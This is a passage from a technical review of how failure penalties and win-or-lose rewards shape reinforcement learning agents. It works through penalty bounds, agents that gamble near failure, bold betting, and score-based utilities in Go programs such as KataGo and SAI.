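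The table gives the minimum C for rewards between 0 and 1. It also gives the equivalent one-off penalty, C/(1 − γ), which we calculated for the case where the episode ends at failure.

| Steps to failure (H) | C per step, γ = 0.99 | One-off, γ = 0.99 | C per step, γ = 0.95 | One-off, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 0.67 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 22 | 1.8 | 36 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 646 | 28,500 | 571,000 |

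Discounting multiplies a penalty that is H steps away by γ^H, so the penalty has to be larger to compensate. When H is large, raising γ may be more practical than raising the penalty.

The result assumes that the agent has a safe action available. If every action leads to failure, the bound doesn't determine which one the agent will choose. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome.

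An appendix outlines an extension to random environments, where an action counts as irrecoverable if it leads to eventual failure with probability at least p, however well the agent acts afterwards. A further assumption is that failure follows within H steps with probability at least q. With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty can satisfy the resulting condition only if qγ^H is greater than p. But q can't exceed p, as stated in the appendix, and γ^H is less than 1, so no penalty is large enough (our algebra).

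The penalty needed to make an agent prefer the safer of two actions grows as their failure rates get closer. If one action fails 10 per cent of the time and another 10.1 per cent, a penalty of F changes the comparison between them by only 0.001F, so F must be more than 1,000 times the extra reward from the riskier action.

Thomas and colleagues also built a learning algorithm around the bound. It learns a model of how the environment responds, uses it to predict ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, with five runs per method. The algorithm earned similar or higher returns than safety methods that don't learn a model, with far fewer violations. When they set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning.

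### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy also the one least likely to end in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards in the task. They called it the Minmax penalty and gave its size as

(R_max − R_min) × diameter / controllability,

or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is more severe. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. The diameter is the longest time that the agent can expect to take to finish an episode, from any state and under any policy that eventually finishes. Controllability is the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of ending safely. The researchers put it at 1 for a deterministic task, and it approaches 0 as chance takes over from the agent's choices.

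The formula follows from reasoning similar to the 0.001F calculation above. By choosing a safer policy, the agent gives up at most the range of rewards times the diameter and reduces its chance of the penalty by at least the controllability. Dividing the first amount by the second gives a penalty large enough to make the safer policy worthwhile.

In the paper's simplest example, the agent loses 1 point per step and can either reach the goal in two steps or enter an unsafe state in one. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also only 1 point, the agent does better by failing immediately than by reaching the goal. The range of rewards is 1, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the Minmax penalty is 2. With any penalty above 2, the agent goes to the goal.

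In a random version of the example, chance sends the agent the wrong way a quarter of the time, and its final step to the goal fails equally often. The controllability then falls to 0.5 and the formula gives a penalty of 4, but any penalty above about 2.3 makes the agent choose the safer route (our arithmetic). The 2023 paper claimed that the formula was exact, but here it is only sufficient. In a later poster, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) instead gave upper and lower bounds for the penalty and stated that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do so efficiently in every case.

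Their practical method uses an approximation. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and the penalty for entering an unsafe state is the difference between them. If its estimates range from −3 to 5, the penalty is 8. This treats controllability as 1, but accidental failures can lower the lowest estimate and so increase the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use the same difference in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it adds no settings for a designer to tune.

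In one of their 2023 experiments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues placed an agent in a small grid with a patch of lava. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its choice a quarter of the time. They compared penalties from 0 to 5 for entering the lava, over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. The agent learned unsafe policies when the penalty was small, and learned more slowly when it was large. The penalty that the agent estimated for itself gave a good balance between safety and learning speed.

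A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among several hazards. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps but ended if the robot hit a hazard, and each method had ten runs. The test compared the Minmax agent with a standard algorithm that received a penalty of 1 for a collision, and with two algorithms that tried to keep collisions at zero. These three algorithms took short, risky routes and continued to hit hazards often. The Minmax agent failed far less often but earned lower returns.

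When the researchers let episodes continue after a collision, which the theory doesn't cover, the Minmax agent was still safer during training but struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The method also applies the same penalty to every failure, whether the agent breaks a vase or hits a child.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani et al., 2025) shows that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with penalties can approximate one with strict safety constraints as closely as a designer likes.

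### When a large penalty stops the agent from acting

These results describe the best policy, which the agent still has to learn. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and its designer wants no more than one collision per million kilometres, so the penalty is 1,000,000. Early in training, a car that crashes every 10 kilometres loses about 100,000 points per kilometre. It would score higher by staying parked, but it couldn't improve its driving that way. Knox and colleagues consider this objection to their own test, since a lenient penalty might be necessary to get the car moving.

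Researchers at the games company Ubisoft encountered something similar when they trained agents to play a team sport on skates (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*). Teams can complete extra laps to make a goal worth more points, but they risk losing their progress if the other side gets the ball. Whenever one team earned a reward, the researchers penalised the other by the full amount, half of it or nothing.

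With the full penalty, the agents played defensively and never attempted goals worth several points. With half the penalty, they attempted these goals often and also defended well. With no penalty, they learned to score these goals quickly but took longer to learn to defend. In an early version, agents trained with penalties eventually stopped doing anything. The researchers fixed this by blocking actions that were impossible at that moment, so the penalties weren't the only cause.

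More recently, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) described how a car can learn not to move. If the car is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, most of its feedback is negative, and it becomes less likely to repeat the actions that came before a collision, such as accelerating. The remedy is to ensure that the car also gets enough positive feedback, especially early in training.

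Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the car improves. With a penalty of 5, a car that crashes every 10 kilometres still averages half a point per kilometre, so it has a reason to keep driving. Once it crashes only every 100 kilometres, the designer can raise the penalty to 50 and the car will still average half a point. The designer keeps raising the penalty until it reaches 1,000,000 (our numbers).

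Knox and colleagues regard the smaller penalties as temporary reward shaping. The designer chooses the true penalty before training, and once the training penalty reaches it, the best policy is the same as if the true penalty had applied throughout, though the car isn't guaranteed to learn that policy. The method also requires a setting where early crashes do little harm, such as a simulator, and the designer must keep raising the penalty even after the car seems to drive well. Another option they mention is to start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

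Even when the agent keeps moving, a larger penalty may not make it much more careful. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained agents to steer around pillars and raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each of the higher values. The agents' distance from the pillars changed "only partially and unreliably", whereas adding a reward term based on a potential field produced a safety margin in every run. The researchers tested only two higher penalties, so a still larger one might work.

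One likely reason is that the agent incurs no collision penalty whether it clears a pillar by a millimetre or by ten centimetres. Once it has learned to avoid hitting the pillars, a larger penalty encourages it to keep further away only if it still expects to make occasional steering errors.

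## Why do agents gamble when every option is losing?

The penalty that Thomas and colleagues calculated makes an agent choose a safe action if it has one, but in an irrecoverable state it has none. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) calls such states in medicine "dead ends". An agent in a dead end will eventually incur the failure penalty, but its actions may still affect when it fails and how much damage the failure does.

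Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, worked out the best policy for an agent in this situation. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions.) The agent gambles when it gets close to failure, even though it is risk-neutral and its reward is linear.

### A line with failure at one end

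The state in Chen's model is a whole number, S, which measures the agent's distance from failure. The safe action changes S by a fixed amount, s. The risky action adds w with probability p and otherwise subtracts ℓ. The reward for each step is the change in S, so a gain of 30 is worth 30 times as much as a gain of 1. If S falls to zero or below, the agent enters an absorbing failure state with a fixed value of zero or less.

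The value of any other state is

V(S) = max{ s + γV(S + s), p[w + γV(S + w)] + (1 − p)[−ℓ + γV(S − ℓ)] }.

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the states that can follow it. The first expression is the value of the safe action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The second is the same sum for the risky action, averaged over winning and losing. The agent picks the action with the larger value.

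Unlike the coin game, this model has no limited liability on ordinary losses. An agent that is 10 away from failure and loses 50 has the full 50 subtracted from its return and also incurs the failure penalty.

### Growth and decline

Chen's main examples are a growth regime and a decline regime, both with a discount factor of 0.95. In the growth regime, both actions improve the agent's position on average, and the risky one improves it more. In the decline regime, both worsen it on average, and the risky one worsens it more.

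| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
| Average of risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Value of failure | −100 | −100,000 |
| Better action for one step alone | risky | safe |
| Best action near failure | safe, in the nearest 30 states | risky, in the nearest 16 states |

In the growth example, an agent within 30 of failure would fail if it lost a gamble. It would then receive the failure penalty and miss any reward it could have earned later, so it moves away from failure one step at a time until it can lose a gamble without failing.

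Even when the agent is further from failure, a loss reduces its value by more than a win of the same size increases it. If all wins and losses are the same size, the ratio of the two effects approaches 1/z, where z is the solution between 0 and 1 of γ[pz + (1 − p)/z] = 1. With a 65 per cent chance of winning (p = 0.65) and γ = 0.95, the ratio is 2.14. Chen compares this asymmetry to the loss aversion that prospect theory describes in people, but here it comes entirely from the risk of failure. Changing the size of the failure penalty did not change the ratio.

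In the decline regime, the agent will eventually fail under any policy. Chen calls its gambling near failure the "hail Mary effect", after the desperate long pass in American football.

### Ten steps from failure

Suppose S is the height in metres of a delivery drone with a failing motor. The drone is 10 metres up, and hitting the ground counts as failure. The safe action lowers the drone by 16 metres per step. The risky action tries to restart the motor, which lifts the drone by 30 metres if it works and drops it by 50 if it doesn't.

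The steady descent brings it to the ground in one step, so its value is

−16 + 0.95 × (−100,000) = −95,016.

The restart fails 60 per cent of the time, and the drone then crashes immediately. If it works, the drone is at 40 metres, and three steps of steady descent take it to 24 metres, 8 metres and the ground. Being at 40 metres is therefore worth at least

−16 − 15.2 − 14.44 − 0.857 × 100,000 ≈ −85,783,

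which makes the restart worth at least

0.4 × (30 − 0.95 × 85,783) + 0.6 × (−50 − 95,000) ≈ −89,616.

The restart is better by about 5,400 points. The actual difference is larger, because the drone can restart its motor again whenever it comes within 16 metres of the ground. By our arithmetic, restarting each time is worth about −86,800.

Multiplying the failure penalty by ten doesn't change the ranking. The steady descent is then worth −950,016 and the restart at least −895,838, so the restart's advantage also grows about tenfold. For a failure penalty of F, the steady descent is worth −16 − 0.95F and the restart at least −35.3 − 0.896F. The steady descent incurs the penalty at once, whereas the restart has a 40 per cent chance of postponing it by three steps, and each step of delay reduces the penalty's discounted size by 5 per cent.

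The restart also adds about 19 points of ordinary losses, so it's worthwhile only if the penalty is large enough for the delay to outweigh them. The break-even penalty is about 357 if the drone descends steadily after a successful restart (our arithmetic). With a penalty of 100, the steady descent scores −111 and the restart −125. A designer who raised the penalty from 100 to 1,000 to discourage crashes would therefore make the drone gamble. In the previous section, a larger penalty made the agent accept less risk, but there it had the option of declining.

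With a penalty of 100, the drone does better by crashing than by staying in the air. Losing 16 points per step forever has a discounted value of −320, and a crash stops those losses. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) describes a related problem with finite penalties for dead ends, where a state from which the agent might still escape can have a higher expected cost than the dead end itself. In the paper's example, this happens however large the penalty is.

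The gamble also depends on discounting. With γ = 1, the penalty F is the same whenever the drone crashes, so it cancels out of the comparison. The steady descent is then better, losing 16 points compared with 37.2 for the restart followed by a steady descent. With γ = 0.99, the restart becomes worthwhile at a penalty of about 1,770, compared with 357 at γ = 0.95 (our arithmetic). Raising the discount factor therefore helps only if the penalty isn't too large.

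### Why convexity is the wrong explanation

Chen found that an agent can gamble where its value function is not convex, even though a convex reward can make an agent prefer a bad gamble. In the growth regime, the value function is S-shaped. It is convex near failure, where the agent plays safe, and concave further away, where it gambles. In the decline regime, the value function is a staircase with a concave outline, and the agent gambles near failure even though the function has no convex region there.

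In the growth regime, the value curve is convex because the agent plays safe. Each safe step brings it closer to the point where it is far enough from failure to take the more profitable risky action. Playing safe forever would be worth 20 points, and the part of the value above 20 grows by about 5 per cent with each step away from failure, so the curve gets steeper. But a lost gamble would take the agent off this part of the curve and into failure, so the curve's local shape doesn't determine what the agent should do.

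In the decline regime, the safe action produces the staircase. Each descent of 16 takes the agent to the equivalent point on the stair below. Each stair is 5 per cent smaller than the one below it, because failure is one more discounted step away.

The drone at 10 metres gambles because a steady descent and a failed restart both put it on the ground, where the continuation value is −100,000. Only a successful restart leads to a better outcome. If we extend the graph below zero, it is flat until it jumps at ground level. This flat region makes the gamble attractive, however the graph curves above ground level.

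### How far the evidence goes

Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of payoffs, probabilities, discount factors and other settings, using value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. In all 69 combinations that were in the decline regime, the best policy gambled in the states nearest failure, so the effect doesn't depend on one choice of numbers. The result doesn't extend to all penalties, because the drone's gamble disappears if the penalty is small enough.

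These policies come from exact calculation with known odds. To test whether an agent would learn the same behaviour from experience, Chen ran tabular Q-learning on the two examples in the table above. This method stores an estimated return for every action in every state and adjusts the estimates after each step. The agent trained for 500,000 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, starting from random positions and choosing a random action half the time. The learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 for growth and 1.00 for decline.

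A high correlation is only weak evidence about behaviour near failure. The test used a line of about 1,000 states, and the agent should gamble in only 16 of them, so errors there would hardly affect the correlation. More relevantly, Chen also reports that the gambling region emerged from learning. Chen describes the exercise as a qualitative reproduction.

The model has one dimension, two actions and a single failure boundary. Chen leaves to future work continuous actions, agents that can't fully observe their state, and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. A network estimates the values of similar states together, so it might blur a region only 16 states wide, or extend the gambling beyond it.

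### Is the gamble a fault?

A designer might want the drone to gamble. Suppose the operator has a 5 per cent chance at each step of regaining full control and preventing the crash. The discount factor of 0.95 would then be the chance that no rescue comes at that step. A steady descent from 10 metres would end in a crash 95 per cent of the time, while restarting the motor whenever the ground is within 16 metres would reduce this to about 87 per cent (our arithmetic). If all crashes were equally bad, restarting the motor would be the better choice.

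If nobody is coming to help, the discount factor may be there only because it makes training easier. The drone would then be gambling for a delay that has no value to its operator.

The gamble is also harmful if some crashes are much worse than others. The last step of the steady descent would take the drone 6 metres below ground level, while a failed restart would take it 40 metres below. Suppose this overshoot measures the force of the impact, and each metre costs the operator $1,000. The steady descent costs $6,000. If the restart fails, it costs $40,000, and if it succeeds, the later descent costs $8,000, for an average of $27,200. The agent's reward distinguishes the two impacts only by a 34-point difference in the ordinary reward for the step. The restart has both the higher expected reward and the higher expected loss, so by the test in the first section, the reward is at fault.

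### Learning to crash with less damage

Driving rewards can have this fault too. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists ignoring severity as a limitation of fixed collision penalties. It suggests including the car's speed at impact, since the damage from each collision is difficult to rate.

Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, used deep reinforcement learning in a driving simulator to compare a fixed penalty with a graded one. Their car had at most 1.5 seconds to brake or steer before a likely collision. One policy lost 1 point for each pedestrian or car occupant involved in a collision. The other lost an amount based on statistical estimates of the risk to each person. For a pedestrian, this risk is 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), where v is the impact speed in km/h. The risk is about 1.5 per cent at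 30 km/h and 18 per cent at 60 km/h (our arithmetic), whereas the fixed penalty was 1 point at both speeds.

Both policies generally did better than braking in a straight line. At 20 metres per second with half a second's warning, the risk of severe injury to pedestrians was 5.4 per cent with braking alone, 2.5 per cent with the fixed penalty and 1.1 per cent with the graded one. Across the 24 reported combinations of speed, warning time and type of victim, the graded penalty gave a lower risk than the fixed one in 11, the same risk in 11 and a higher risk in two (our count). The two higher-risk cases were both at the highest speed, 30 metres per second, and the shortest warning, half a second. This early work suggests that grading the penalty can reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that the fixed penalty led the car to gamble.

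Humanoid robots sometimes can't avoid falling. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to recognise an unavoidable fall about 0.4 seconds before impact and another to take control and limit the damage. The second network's penalty increases with the force of each contact, and a given force counts 1,000 times as much on the head or hands as on the shins or shoulders.

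In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the robot damaged itself most when its ordinary walking policy stayed in control. The peak contact force averaged 4,036 newtons under that policy, about 3,130 when the robot held a fixed pose, and 1,279 under the new policy. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) also found that an ordinary standing and walking policy produced greater contact forces than holding a fixed pose.

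A robot that keeps trying to walk as it hits the ground looks much like Chen's agent, but neither experiment tested whether the shape of a failure penalty caused this behaviour. Shi and colleagues note that their ordinary policy had no special training for falls, which may be enough to explain it. The new reward was also hard to design. When they directly rewarded the robot for bracing itself with its arms, it pushed them out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. They got better results by penalising contact forces, strain on the joints and similar signs of damage, and letting the robot find its own way to fall.

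### Foraging before dusk

Biologists have studied a similar choice in animals that may starve. McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, review a model of an animal that needs energy reserves of at least c at dusk to survive the night. It has reserves of x, and T hours remain. Two food sources offer the same average gain per hour, μ, but one varies more than the other. If the animal has to choose one source for the whole period, its probability of survival is approximately

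Φ[(x + μT − c)/(σ√T)],

where σ measures the variability of the source and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets into a probability.

The best choice depends on whether the animal expects to have enough energy at dusk to survive. Suppose it has 8 units and gains an average of 2 per hour from either source, so it expects to have 16 after four hours. The standard deviation of the hourly gain is 1 for the steady source and 3 for the variable one. If the animal needs 14 units, it has an 84 per cent chance of surviving on the steady source and a 63 per cent chance on the variable one. If it needs 18, the chances are 16 and 37 per cent (our numbers). Under the daily energy budget rule, the animal should therefore choose the steady source if the average gain is enough for survival, and the variable one if it isn't.

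An animal that can switch between sources does better if it keeps applying the rule. When its expected reserves at dusk exactly equal what it needs, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it uses only one source, whichever it chooses. If it can switch, its chance is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), which is 75 per cent in this example. Here σ₂ belongs to the variable source.

The parallel with Chen's model is only partial. The foraging animal gambles to meet a requirement by a deadline and may survive indefinitely, whereas Chen's agent gambles to postpone an inevitable failure. McNamara and Houston also discuss a model without a deadline, in which the animal dies as soon as its reserves reach zero. They note that it is sure to starve if its average gain is zero or negative, and set that case aside. If the average gain is positive and nothing interrupts foraging, the animal's best choice in the simplest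 version of the model is the steadier source at every level of reserves, which resembles the caution near failure in Chen's growth regime.

*Optimal foraging of a reproducing animal as a discounted reward problem* (1994) adds discounting, in the form of a constant risk of death from predators, weather and other causes. The animal can reproduce once its reserves reach a critical level. Its best policy is to play safe when reserves are low and gamble when they are high, and a higher risk of death widens the range of reserves over which it gambles. Discounting therefore encourages gambling here too, but at the opposite end of the line from Chen's decline regime.

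*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* applies a similar idea to people who lack the resources to meet their basic needs. In its "desperation threshold" model, utility is almost flat below the threshold and then rises steeply. This makes the utility function convex there, so people below the threshold should take risks. Convexity explains the gamble in this model, unlike in Chen's.

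According to *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings*, extensive tests of the energy budget rule in real animals have given it only weak support.

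## What does a win-or-lose reward do to an agent that is behind?

An animal that needs a fixed amount of energy by dusk gains nothing from falling only slightly short. Many reinforcement learning tasks work the same way. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a target and 0 for anything else, as in board games or pass-or-fail grading of language models. Without discounting, the value of a state is then the probability of reaching the target from there.

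A win-or-lose reward gives every failure the same score. Suppose a trading agent has $25 and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches $100. If it stops trading, it keeps the $25 but scores 0, the same as if it had lost everything. Any bet that could lead to $100 therefore has a higher expected reward than stopping, however likely it is to lose the whole $25.

### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how such a gambler should bet in a game called red-and-black. The gambler wins or loses the amount she stakes on each bet, and plays until she reaches her target or has nothing left. Under "bold play", she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) states their result that if the chance of winning each bet is below one half, no other strategy gives a better chance of reaching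 the target.

Suppose the agent wins each bet with probability 0.4. Under bold play, it stakes its $25 and, if it wins, stakes the resulting $50. It needs to win both bets, so its chance of success is 0.4² = 0.16.

Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives the corresponding formula for a gambler who always stakes the same amount:

[(q/p)^x − 1]/[(q/p)^a − 1].

Here p is the chance of winning a bet, q is the chance of losing it, and x and a are the starting sum and the target, both measured in stakes. With stakes of $1, x is 25 and a is 100, so the chance of success is (1.5²⁵ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰⁰ − 1), or about 6 in 10¹⁴. The table compares four strategies, with figures we calculated from Siegrist's formulas.

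| Stake | Chance of reaching $100 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 16% | 1.4 | $45 |
| $25 each time | 12.3% | 2.5 | $63 |
| $5 each time | 0.2% | 24.8 | $124 |
| $1 each time | 0.000000000006% | 125 | $125 |

The last column explains the others. With these odds, the agent loses an average of 20 cents for every dollar it stakes. It always finishes with $100 or nothing, so its average final sum in dollars equals its percentage chance of success. It maximises that chance by staking as little in total as possible. Bold play stakes an average of $45 in total and so loses an average of $9, which leaves $16, or a 16 per cent chance. An agent that bets $1 at a time stakes so much in total that, on average, it loses almost all of its $25.

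If the designer cares about the money, the agent should walk away with $25. Bold play leaves it with $9 less on average but has a higher expected reward, so by the test in the first section, the fault is in the reward.

The agent becomes less reckless as it nears the target. With $75, it stakes only the $25 it still needs and has a 64 per cent chance of success. Bold play is the wrong strategy when the odds are favourable. If the agent wins each bet with probability 0.6, it reaches $100 from $25 only 36 per cent of the time under bold play, but 99.996 per cent of the time with $1 bets (our arithmetic). *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* finds the same contrast between opponents in an equilibrium where the disadvantaged player bets boldly and the favoured one timidly.

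Bold play isn't the only optimal strategy. An agent with $37.50 has a 25.6 per cent chance of success if it stakes the whole sum, and the same chance if it starts by staking $12.50 and aims for $50 first. The theorem does not cover every variation of the game either. Schweinsberg notes that bold play remains optimal in red-and-black if the gambler discounts later success, but may not be if the odds depend on how much she has. He also proves that, under some caps on the stake, betting slightly less than the maximum is better at certain points.

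An agent that has to learn from experience won't know the odds in advance. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) shows that a gambler who doesn't know the odds can still use strategies that come close to the best possible chance of winning, whatever the odds are.

### Go programs that are ahead or behind

In the board game Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Because Black moves first, White receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that first beat top professionals, learned from a reward that depended only on whether it won, not on the margin, as did many later programs.

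A program rewarded only for winning gives points away when it is well ahead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, explain that observers first took AlphaGo's "slack" moves for mistakes, then realised that the program had no preference for efficient moves once a win was secure. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen put the threshold for this "safe play mode" at a win probability of roughly 98 per cent. In one online game where they suspected a player of using a program, White's moves were almost perfect until the estimated win probability reached 98 per cent at move 86. The moves then became less precise, but the win probability hardly changed.

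Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, measured the effect on a 9×9 board. They compared Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, with their own program, SAI, set to seek larger margins. Each played 200 games as White against the same weaker opponent. Two strong amateurs then assessed 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. Leela Zero had won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The assessors found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. But Leela Zero won all 200 of its games, while SAI won 194.

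A program that is behind has an incentive to gamble. Suppose it can either play safely and lose by 10 points, or invade its opponent's territory, with a 5 per cent chance of winning by 5 points and a 95 per cent chance of losing by 40. A program rewarded only for winning will invade. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that strong players of many strategy games behave similarly, choosing simple moves when ahead and seeking "complication" when behind.

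If no move offers a realistic chance of winning, the program may play aimlessly rather than boldly, because its estimates are all close to zero and barely distinguish good moves from bad ones. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) trained a small-board version of Leela Zero several times on a 7×7 board with a komi of 9.5. Perfect play gives a draw at a komi of 9, so Black couldn't win against a perfect opponent. Once the program played almost perfectly as White, its play as Black typically became worse in random ways, which the researchers attributed to the training process searching for some trick that would produce an "impossible win". This observation comes from a footnote about a very small board, so the evidence for how these programs play when behind is much weaker than the evidence that they play slackly when ahead.

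### KataGo's score utility

The Go program KataGo counted the score as well as the result. Wu, its developer, wanted it to be more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap. In the 2020 version, the program chose moves to maximise the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan[(x − x₀)/b],

where x is the final margin in points, b is the width of the board, c sets the importance of the score, and x₀ is the margin at the centre of the curve. The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second increases with the margin but flattens out far from x₀, and always stays between −c and c. Wu set c to 0.5 at the start of the main training run and to 0.4 after two days.

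When c = 0.4, the score term has a range of 0.8, so it can't outweigh the utility difference of 2 between a certain win and a certain loss, but it can outweigh a small chance of winning. The next table shows the minimum chance of success at which the invasion is better than losing by 10 points (our arithmetic, for a 19×19 board and c = 0.4).

| What the program maximises | Chance of success needed |
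|---|---|
| Wins only | any chance above 0 |
| KataGo's formula, centred on a level score (x₀ = 0) | 7% |
| KataGo's formula, centred on the expected loss (x₀ = −10) | 11% |
| Average margin | 67% |

The score term is in effect a bounded penalty, because the curve flattens as losses grow. If a failed invasion means losing by 100 points instead of 40, the chance of success needed to justify it rises only from 11 to 14 per cent, and no loss could raise it above 16 per cent.

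The flattening can even reward a bad gamble. Suppose KataGo is certain to lose by 30 points if it plays safely. Another move has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 3 points and a 5 per cent chance of losing a further 90. That move loses 1.65 points on average, but the formula scores it about 0.02 higher than safe play, because a 90-point loss counts for only about nine times as much as a 3-point gain. Wu chose the formula's shape so that the program wouldn't chase unlikely large gains or avoid unlikely large losses.

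At the start of each search for a move, KataGo set x₀ to the margin that its neural network predicted for the current position. Without this re-centring, a program far behind would be on the flat part of the curve. For a program expecting to lose by 60 points, the added penalty for losing by 90 is only 0.025 if the curve is centred on a level score, but 0.256 if it is centred on −60, so re-centring makes the incentive to avoid the extra loss roughly ten times as strong.

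The choice of centre also affects gambles that are fair in points. The curve is convex below its centre, so with x₀ fixed at zero, a program 60 points behind would prefer an even chance of gaining or losing 30 points to staying where it was. With the curve centred on −60, the gain and the loss cancel exactly. If the program then loses 30 points, the next search centres the curve on the new expected score. This moves KataGo's reference point with its position, so the score term gives it no special reason to win those points back.

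These calculations treat the possible results as known, whereas KataGo estimated the score term from a predicted mean and spread. Wu measured the effects of several training techniques by removing them one at a time, but did not isolate the effect of the score utility. The formula shows how the incentive changed, but there is no measurement of how often that change prevented a gamble. Later versions of KataGo may use different settings.

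### SAI's imaginary bonus points

SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, still learned from wins and losses, but it estimated how its chance of winning would change if it received extra points. Its formula for this chance was

1/(1 + e^(−β(m + x))),

where m is the expected margin including komi, x is the number of bonus points, and β measures how settled the game is. When SAI was behind, it could evaluate its moves as though it had a bonus, and when it was ahead, as though it had a penalty.

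Suppose SAI predicts a 10-point loss and β is 0.5. Its chance of winning is about 0.7 per cent, and a move that recovers 2 points raises this only to 1.8 per cent. With an imaginary bonus of 10 points, the same move raises the chance from 50 to 73 per cent, so the search can easily identify it as good. The bonus also makes the invasion unattractive, because its chance of success is still only about 5 per cent, while playing safely is now rated at 50 per cent (our numbers).

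Two settings determined the range of bonuses over which SAI averaged its chance of winning. At one extreme it used only its real chance, and at the other it treated every position as even. It chose the range from the current position and kept it fixed during the search, so a mistake in an imagined continuation didn't lead to a larger bonus.

In 2019, Morandin and colleagues tested several settings using three strong versions of SAI, with 400 games for each match-up. In one test, SAI sought points against an ordinary copy of itself, sometimes only when its estimated chance of winning was above a threshold. The table gives the average results for one of the stronger settings.

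| When SAI sought extra points | Games won as Black | Games won as White |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 69.2% |
| Always | 0.8% | 50.8% |
| Only above a 50% chance of winning | 26.8% | 52.5% |
| Only above a 70% chance of winning | 28.7% | 60.0% |

Black was at a slight disadvantage because SAI estimated the fair komi at 7 points and White received 7.5. As Black, SAI lost almost every game if it always sought points, but did nearly as well as usual if it stopped when behind. Most of the extra losses as Black therefore came from playing for points in positions where it needed to play for a win. As White, the 50 per cent threshold made little difference, and the higher threshold recovered only about half of the lost wins.

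Against much weaker opponents, the bonus sometimes helped SAI recover. In one test, its weakest opponent began with two black stones on the board, and SAI received 6.5 points in partial compensation. Two of the three strong versions won fewer than 5 per cent of these games when they used their real chance of winning. With a moderate bonus, they won 12.0 and 22.5 per cent. The third version did no better with the bonus, a larger bonus did not improve the results further, and the results in less extreme positions were inconsistent.

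Morandin and colleagues had expected the bonus to help SAI keep its position solid until the weaker player made a mistake. SAI had learned its win probabilities mainly by playing against itself, so these probabilities may have been too low for games against a weaker opponent, who would let it back into the game more often. In such a case, an agent may be more likely to win by seeking points than by maximising an inaccurate estimate of its chance of winning.

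### Training on the score alone

A simpler remedy for slack play would be to make the margin the reward. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, tried this by modifying Leela Zero for a 9×9 board. The network learned to predict the final margin, divided by the 81 points on the board, instead of the chance of winning. The researchers also stopped the program from resigning and made it keep playing as long as it could improve its score.

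After every 2,000 games of self-play, the newly trained network played 400 games against the best previous one and replaced it if it won at least 55 per cent of them. So although training rewarded points, the researchers selected networks for winning. They stopped after 1.4 million games, when 80,000 games had passed without a replacement.

The resulting program played Go competently but lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers. Its only win was in one of the five games where it searched 20,000 positions per move instead of 400. It was rated about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a gap that implies about one win in 5,600 games between them.

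The program was clearly ahead in several of the games against Metta. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin instead of accepting a narrow win, and lost as a result. It also did not sacrifice a few stones for a better final result.

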